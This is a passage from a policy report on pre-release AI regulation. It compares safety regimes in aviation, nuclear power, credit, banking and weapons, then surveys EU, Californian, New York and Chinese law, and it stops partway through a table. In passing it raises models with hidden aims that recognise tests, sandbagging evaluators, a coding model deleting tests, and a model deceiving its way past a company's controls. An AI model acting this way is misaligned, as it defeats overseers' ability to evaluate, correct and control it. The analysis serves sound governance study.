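The Boeing 737 MAX shows that knowing what every line of code does isn't enough. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so it added a control system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots lost control of both aircraft, and 346 people died.

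MCAS did what its programmers had written, but the people who had to make decisions about it didn't know enough. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement, but the officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had since raised the amount MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that weren't in close contact, which made it hard for anyone there to see its full effect.

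The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own staff. US law lets the agency appoint a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, because it could never employ enough specialists. After the crashes, the United States grounded the MAX for 20 months. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and gave the FAA more say over which employees do the checking. Congress did not end delegation, and in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates for newly built MAX aircraft, a job the agency had taken over in 2019.

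Certification still has a remarkable record overall, but these failures carry over to AI more easily than the successes. An AI regulator would depend on the developer's staff even more than the FAA does, since they have the model and the best tools for studying it. Developers also keep changing a model while others evaluate it, so a rule would have to specify which changes require a new review. Somebody at the regulator would also need to see the whole argument.

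### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators require applicants to understand a plant well because nobody can test a meltdown on the real one. The applicant has to calculate what would happen if, for example, a main cooling pipe broke. Engineers can do this because they have equations for heat, pressure and the chain reaction, and have checked them in smaller experiments.

In Britain, nuclear operators need a licence and a safety case, which they keep up to date for as long as the plant exists. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal use of safety cases to British nuclear power in 1965. The regulator can also set hold points, where work stops until it gives permission to continue, for example before the first fuel goes into the reactor. In the United States, a company can apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for both together. Even with a combined licence, the Nuclear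 Regulatory Commission must find that the finished plant meets its criteria before the operator starts it up. In 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months, but reactors still need a licence.

The Chernobyl accident shows why controlling a system requires understanding it. In April 1986, during a test, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drove control rods into the reactor. The rods had graphite tips, which, in the reactor's unusual state that night, at first increased the power in part of the core. Within seconds the reactor exploded. Its designers had known about this effect since tests at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made sure that the operators knew.

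*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows heavily from nuclear regulation. At first, a developer might have to submit a structured safety argument before a large training run, as operators do before building a reactor. Regulators could later require developers to get approval for such runs, and eventually decide whether to authorise release. If independent tests didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

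The comparison with nuclear regulation works well for enforcement because, as Belfield points out, frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers, and regulators could focus on five to ten companies. The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence of safety. A nuclear safety case rests on physics that the regulator can check independently. In Belfield's scheme, the decision to release a model would rest mainly on tests of its behaviour, because there is no comparable theory of how a model behaves.

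### Credit

US credit law goes further than drug law in one respect, because a decision can be unlawful if the lender can't explain it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied the regulation to machine learning. The bureau took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. It added that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. This is very close to a rule against using systems one doesn't understand.

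The regulation requires much less understanding than it seems to, though. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if nobody can see how that relates to repaying a loan.

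The interpretation also lets the lender choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 30 points for length of residence, 45 for income and 35 for existing debts, and a refused applicant gets 12, 40 and 20. The shortfalls are 18, 5 and 15 points, so the lender would name length of residence and existing debts as the reasons.

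Identifying which factors determined a credit score is easy when the score is a sum of points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on debts, residence and many other inputs, so lenders often use a second method to estimate which factors mattered. The bureau warned in 2022 that such explanations are approximations that lenders must be able to validate, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret. Researchers have the same problem validating explanations of frontier models.

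The CFPB withdrew the circular in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), along with 66 other guidance documents. One of them, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), had warned lenders not to pick reasons from a standard checklist unless they were accurate. Russell Vought, the acting director, wrote that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He added that the bureau was cutting back enforcement and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that wasn't binding. He did not argue that the circular had misread the law.

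Lenders must still give reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it. The bureau's 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July, and none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice of reasons. A lender with a model it cannot explain therefore has the same legal duty as in 2022, but a federal agency is less likely to enforce it. States may do some of the enforcement instead. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes a 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender, partly over AI models that could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

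A credit rule of this kind would suit an AI system that makes one sort of decision from a fixed list of inputs. It would be of little use for a general-purpose model, which can receive any text and may carry out a thousand steps before anything goes wrong. Knowing which inputs mattered in one decision also doesn't let anyone predict what the model will do next. The principle that complexity is no excuse could still apply to AI if somebody enforces it.

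### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to estimate how much they could lose, and a bad model can cost billions. In 2011 US bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that made "effective challenge" central to how banks should manage them. This means banks should have their models examined by people who know enough to criticise them, are independent enough to do it honestly, and have enough standing to force changes.

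Reviewing a model before it is used doesn't always catch its errors. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for the risk in a portfolio of credit derivatives. Its reviewers approved the model, although it ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers where the modeller had meant to divide by their average, which made the risk look much smaller. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio that year. The model wasn't the only cause, but a reviewer with time to check the spreadsheets and the authority to delay the model could have found the mistake.

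On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. The new guidance retains effective challenge and the expectation that banks normally validate a model before first using it, though they may start earlier if the need is urgent and they limit its use. Validation includes checking the model's design and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

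The new guidance is less strict about theory. For some models, supervisors accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating how the model works in theory. Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, the models that are hardest to understand, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to request information about how banks use these systems. Banks must still decide on suitable controls for them themselves.

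Effective challenge may be the easiest part of these precedents to copy, because it concerns the reviewers and doesn't depend on a theory of how models work. A frontier developer could now give a team the expertise, independence and authority to stop a release. The team might still be unable to find out whether a model had hidden aims, but it could say so and hold the model back.

### Autonomous weapons

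The US Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The central requirement of the January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than the meaningful human control that campaigners want, and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

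The directive turns this into requirements that engineers can test. A weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see what state it is in and switch functions off. The relevant personnel must also be able to explain the technology, although the directive doesn't specify how much they have to explain.

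At the US Defense Department, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three, including two of the same officials, must approve them again before they are fielded. If the department later changes a weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the weapon must go through both reviews again. An AI law could copy this rule almost word for word. A similar rule would have required a new review of Boeing's change to MCAS, if officials had applied it.

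The directive has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover cyber weapons, and senior officials don't have to review supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against fast attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Supervised defensive weapons can be dangerous too. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. A Patriot crew has only seconds to question the system's output.

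An official told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon and only sets requirements. The department reviews weapons itself, mostly in private, so outsiders can't tell how often the reviews have stopped or changed one. Some defence officials found the process intimidating, and the 2023 revision added a flowchart to guide them through it.

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July the update was still pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticized the use of the main terms for different kinds of autonomous weapon as if they were interchangeable. Nguyen and Horowitz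 note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places responsibility for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators.

A yearly review makes sense when the technology moves this fast, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to weaken the policy. Congress could make the principle harder to remove. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill in June to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

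The approach carries over to AI products only in part. The department knows what each weapon is for, trains everyone who uses it and can take it out of service, whereas the developer of a public chatbot can at most withdraw it.

### Two new rules from 2026

In October 2026 an AI from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit, in a state-approved pilot. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how supervision loosens as the pilot goes on. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review prescriptions after they are issued, and later they check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

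In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the pilot moves from control to oversight after 100 patients. Nobody has to understand the model at any point. This seems reasonable for acne creams, where a wrong choice usually does little harm and the patient can stop using the cream. The patient numbers would be too small for anything much more dangerous. If physicians find no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate of such errors could still be 3%. After 500 patients it could be 0.6%, and an error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of never having appeared.

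The pilot is too new to show whether this works, and a low error count could mean either that few prescriptions are wrong or that reviewers are missing the mistakes. The state could plant some wrong prescriptions to see whether reviewers catch them. But the general design is a good model for AI, because it lets a company earn more freedom with evidence from real use while somebody can still step in. It would be even better if each step depended on the error rate as well as the number of patients.

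The other new rule applies to people who use AI, not to the AI itself. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they must submit a video in which one of them explains the paper. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

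Mathematicians can often have a computer check a proof, but some still want humans to understand it, even when the result may not be in doubt. A field will have trouble building on correct theorems that nobody understands. Supporters of an understanding requirement for AI could similarly argue that even if a model passes every test, engineers who don't know why it behaves well will find it harder to build a safe successor.

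A video is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote and nobody interrupts with a question. Barrett and colleagues' test using planted errors would be harder to fake, but would take much more of the committee's time. The rule also hasn't discouraged many people from submitting. The list of submissions in November 2026 had 1,665 papers, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received. The rule may still help, since the committee can reject papers whose authors plainly don't understand them, and there might have been even more submissions without it.

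### When regulators accept tests instead of understanding

Regulators accept tests most readily when the tests resemble real use, the harm is common enough to show up in them, each failure hurts few people, and somebody can withdraw the product. Medicines mostly meet these conditions, and so do acne prescriptions in Utah. Regulators also ask for knowledge of the design when the permitted failure rate is far too low to measure, as with aircraft software, or when nobody can stage the accident, as with a reactor.

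By that standard, tests are enough for many AI failures. A model that sometimes gives bad tax advice is much like a drug with side effects. But a model that might have hidden aims is different because it may recognise the tests, and it could fail everywhere at once because millions of users get the same weights. So the lithium example is a good objection to requiring a full explanation of every model, but a poor argument for relying on test results to release a model that could cause a catastrophe.

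AI regulators might not insist on understanding in those cases. Aircraft and nuclear regulators can insist on it because engineers can provide it. When bank supervisors faced models that nobody could explain, they left those models out of the guidance. An AI regulator that demanded an explanation no developer could give would come under great pressure to leave such systems out of its rules too.

A regulator could avoid some of that pressure by letting developers trade one kind of evidence for the other. The FDA, which normally requires trials, has started to accept knowledge of how a treatment works in place of some trial evidence. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior FDA officials, described a "plausible mechanism pathway" in the New England Journal of Medicine for treatments tailored to genetic diseases so rare that a normal trial is impossible. The agency would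 consider approving such a treatment after success in a few patients, if it acts on the known cause of the disease and doctors can confirm that it reached its target. For AI, a developer that could explain the relevant part of its model, and show that the explanation held up when engineers altered that part, might get a wider release or a shorter trial period. A developer with only test results would have to accept a narrow release and close supervision for longer.

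## What existing AI law requires before release

No AI law in force in December 2026 requires developers to show that people understand a general-purpose model before releasing it. A European Union rule that covers both understanding and control will apply from December 2027, but only to AI in certain sensitive uses. For frontier models, the EU requires developers to assess and reduce risks, while California requires them to publish a summary of what their risk assessments found. New York will require much the same as California from January 2027. China requires companies to pass a review before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the review is mostly about the content the chatbot produces.

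| Law | Systems | Before what | What the developer must show | Who judges | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | Sale or first use | That people can oversee, override and stop it | Usually the developer | No sale; fines |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | The most capable general-purpose models | No single step; the duties last as long as the model | That it has tested the model and reduced its risks | The EU's AI Office, usually afterwards | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal |
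| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release | A published summary of its risk assessments | Nobody approves it | Fines up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Release | The same, plus who owns the company | Nobody approves it | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could sway public opinion | Opening to the public | That content and training data meet set standards | Internet regulators | No launch |

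All five put the burden on the developer. They differ most in whether anyone else has to be satisfied before the release goes ahead.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the closest existing law to the one-sentence rule. It applies to "high-risk" systems, mostly those used for purposes the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan and helping the police assess evidence. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

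If a program ranks job applicants, for example, the recruiter in charge of it must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the program, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its rankings correctly. The recruiter must also be able to ignore or reverse a ranking, and to halt the program with a stop button or something similar. The provider has to help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias.

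This requirement does apply before release, because the provider must check the system against the Act and declare that it complies before selling it. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the checking itself. The understanding required is also modest. A recruiter might need to know that the program does badly with people who have taken career breaks, but nobody has to know why training had that effect. The Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

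*Human Oversight*, a critique of the European Commission's original proposal for the article, objected that the duty fell on designers, so the people overseeing a system could argue that it didn't apply to them. Article 26 of the adopted Act partly addresses this by obliging organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The critique also compared requiring human oversight without measuring whether it works to "rubber stamping", and the adopted oversight article still sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. Given what Green and later experimenters found about human reviewers, a company could comply on paper and still have a recruiter who approves nearly everything.

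None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The delay also exempts more systems, because those already on the market when the rules begin will mostly stay exempt until their providers significantly change the design.

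Even after 2027, the article won't cover a frontier model itself. A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system, but a hiring program built on the same model is.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These rules have applied since August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

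Under Article 55, developers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't set a level of risk above which a developer may not release the model.

The 2025 Code of Practice comes closer. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and a developer can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is very close to the definition of control that a release rule would need.

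A signatory must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept and leave a safety margin. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It then sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what is in effect a short safety case: a report that justifies the decision and lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The AI Office normally gets the report by the day of release, but doesn't have to approve it.

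The Code forbids developers from releasing a model until they show that its risks are acceptable, but each developer largely writes the test and judges the result. Putting limits in writing still helps, because a company can't quietly change them when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The Code is much weaker than aircraft certification, though, where a regulator can refuse approval. Signing it is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined and must comply with the Act by some other means.

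The Code also requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose. This was far-sighted for 2025, but nobody can yet measure how much of the risk remains. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it did what it could and still not know whether that was enough.

One of the Act's annexes comes closest to requiring understanding in Hubinger's sense. It requires developers to document their training methods, the reasons for their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for. An engineer could meet these requirements for a coding model by writing that training rewarded passing tests. The annex doesn't require the developer to say whether the model learned to fix bugs or to delete the tests.

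### What Brussels can enforce

The European Commission couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the company to fix problems, impose fines and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

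Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. The Commission is not required to do so, however, so a developer may launch without waiting for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

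The evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). They would have to keep up with developers that now release several models a year, each with a long system card. The omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Formal requests should make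 it less likely that the EU learns of incidents this way, but they mostly help officials find out about incidents after they have happened.

Enforcement of Article 14 will depend much more on national authorities, and many of them are behind schedule. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites.

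### California requires publication

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new frontier model. The report must summarise their risk assessments, the results and how involved outside evaluators were.

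The words "or concurrently with" mean that a developer may publish the evidence when it releases the model. A system card counts as the report, so Anthropic's practice of publishing one on launch day is enough. A developer could presumably report that it used no outside evaluators.

SB 53 is stronger than a pure disclosure law in that it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If OpenAI promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, breaking that promise is illegal. A developer can therefore set itself a pre-release requirement that the state will enforce, but it can also change that requirement. It has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and explain why, so on the face of the text it could drop a safeguard, release the model the next day, and justify the change four weeks later. It would not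 risk an order to stop, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit over misleading statements.

The fines are small, at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The law mentions control mainly as something that can be lost. A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is one of the catastrophic risks a company has to consider, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers must report a loss of control to the state within 15 days if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a developer would have to report a similar incident only if the model had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a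 materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute at length whether an incident met that test.

The law also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This includes the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The summaries are confidential, so only officials can notice if one lacks detail.

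Lawmakers had considered stricter requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could still shut a model down in an emergency and, from 2030, to undergo yearly outside audits. Neither requirement is in the final law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, not just disclose whether they could.

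*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives the best defence of starting with disclosure, which is that SB 53 gets companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. Amodei gave much the same reason for Anthropic's early support of transparency laws. The argument is reasonable, but it makes SB 53's failure to ask about shutdown harder to excuse, because answering would have taken companies almost no effort and produced exactly the evidence that a later rule on control would need. SB 53 is also weaker on verification than on disclosure so far. Protected whistleblowers can tell officials when a company breaks the law, but SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to test a model.

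The threshold is based on the computing power used to make a model, so it can miss a capable model that a small company has made with little computing power by distillation. The California Legislature anticipated a similar problem and wrote that models from smaller companies might need a further law.

### Auditors that nobody has to hire

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about the people who check AI systems. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which will be auditors with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI. The second, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits that a company needs to comply with state law, and they may not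 negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire one of these auditors. SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system in California. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write safety standards, including some well above the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

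A developer might still hire an auditor for its own protection. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that the system passed an audit, though this doesn't settle the case. The two laws could also matter later if a legislature wants to require outside checks before release. It would need qualified people to do them, and California should have a list of such people by 2029.

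### New York took its release ban out

New York came closer than California to forbidding dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with a disclosure law much like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

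The amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Under the final law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, not the safety of its models. A company that doesn't file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

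New York is stricter than California in a few ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also make rules, and may consider requiring developers to report and publish more. The office might use this power to ask developers how quickly they can stop every copy of a model, a question California's lawmakers decided not to include. It would be harder for the office to make release depend on the answer, because its power concerns what developers disclose.

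### China requires a review before launch

China has required some generative AI services to get official approval before release since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers any general chatbot. Officials also test the model, and the service can't lawfully open until they are satisfied. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

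The national standard sets specific tests, unlike anything in the American laws. Testers must put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations, but not the model escaping human control. Its pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which is tolerable when the harm is embarrassing text but not when it is a catastrophe.

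When officials inspect a service, the measures require the company to explain how its algorithm works and where its training data came from. Officials can ask for this at any time. This duty resembles a requirement to understand the system, but the rule doesn't specify how deep the explanation must go, and no developer anywhere could give a full one. The measures also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

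Chinese officials have paid more attention to loss of control since then, mostly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025, shows growing concern about losing control of AI and the abuse of open models (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). According to the state-run China Daily, the researcher Wang Yingchun thinks the framework's main aim has changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he calls a "major leap".

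The same body went into more detail in May 2026, when it published ethics guidelines that stress human leadership over AI systems (Jiang and Shi, *China promotes human-centered AI governance*, 2026). *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina) describes plans for new standards on AI agents and a report that proposes limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for an international agreement on AI and picked statements that suggest one is possible, so its collection is evidence of what leaders are willing to say, not of what Chinese companies must do.

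These documents could still become rules quickly. China already has the review, the officials and the power to refuse, so regulators could add a test of control to the existing list faster than California or New York could create a review from nothing. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes how China tends to regulate one application at a time, including AI agents in 2026.

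### A model that might have hidden aims

Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model in January 2027, and its auditors say they can't rule out hidden aims. In California and New York, the developer could disclose this in its public report and release the model the same day, provided its own framework allowed it. In the EU, it would have to assess the risk and take steps to reduce it. If it had signed the Code, it would also have to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable and send the AI Office its reasons. The office might disagree and order the model off the market, but by then people would be using it. If the developer had published the weights, the order would come too late to stop copies from spreading.

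In China, the model could well pass. A model with hidden aims has every reason to answer 1,000 test questions politely.

California and New York require disclosure, and the EU requires developers to assess and reduce risk. China requires permission, but for something else. From 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require a demonstration that people can control a system, and will require that its users know what it does badly. None of the four places requires a developer to explain, before release, why its model behaves well.

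Most other countries have less law on this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), written by researchers in Beijing with contributors from several countries, compared 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. Most countries did better on setting up institutions than on technical evaluation or checking compliance. The study relied on public documents, which may miss what governments do in private and can't show whether published arrangements work. It recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment, and keep the means to take over from the system or shut it down, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

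## Bills, pledges and calls for a ban until control is shown

Companies, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed more than a dozen ways to fill the gap these laws leave. The proposals range in strength from promises that a company can drop when it likes to a permanent ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

### Promises

Several frontier developers have promised in writing to hold back a model under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists some of these promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI more recently made similar promises to stop development.

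A typical company framework covers the company's most capable models and restricts further development or release until the safeguards match what the model can do. The company has to show that they match, and it judges the evidence itself. If it can't show this, it is supposed to stop, but few laws outside California would force it to.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so part of the shortfall would be easy to fix. Most companies had set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and hadn't specified which abilities would make them pause. The researchers graded documents, though, and a company can behave better or worse than its document suggests.

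Sanders's office complained in September 2026 that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their words. This was a little harsh even then, because OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training that summer. Since then, Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is also keeping new frontier models from the general public until it has better tools for detecting misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). These are real sacrifices, but Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), and nobody outside the company could have required them.

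The US government also reviews frontier systems under a voluntary framework that supports President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was still confidential in September, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it. While it is secret, outsiders can't tell what a company has to show or whether a bad result has any consequence.

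The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is public. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the title doesn't limit the accord to superhuman systems. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The deadlines require companies to set up the teams and hire the auditors, but don't make any release depend on what either group finds.

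The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, has a wider membership but weaker commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They didn't agree on a deadline or a common limit on risk. A signatory could release a model that failed an outside test without breaking its pledge. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

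### Proposed duties

Eight proposals would go further and impose duties by law. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Systems | Act | Showing | Burden | Judge | Consequence |
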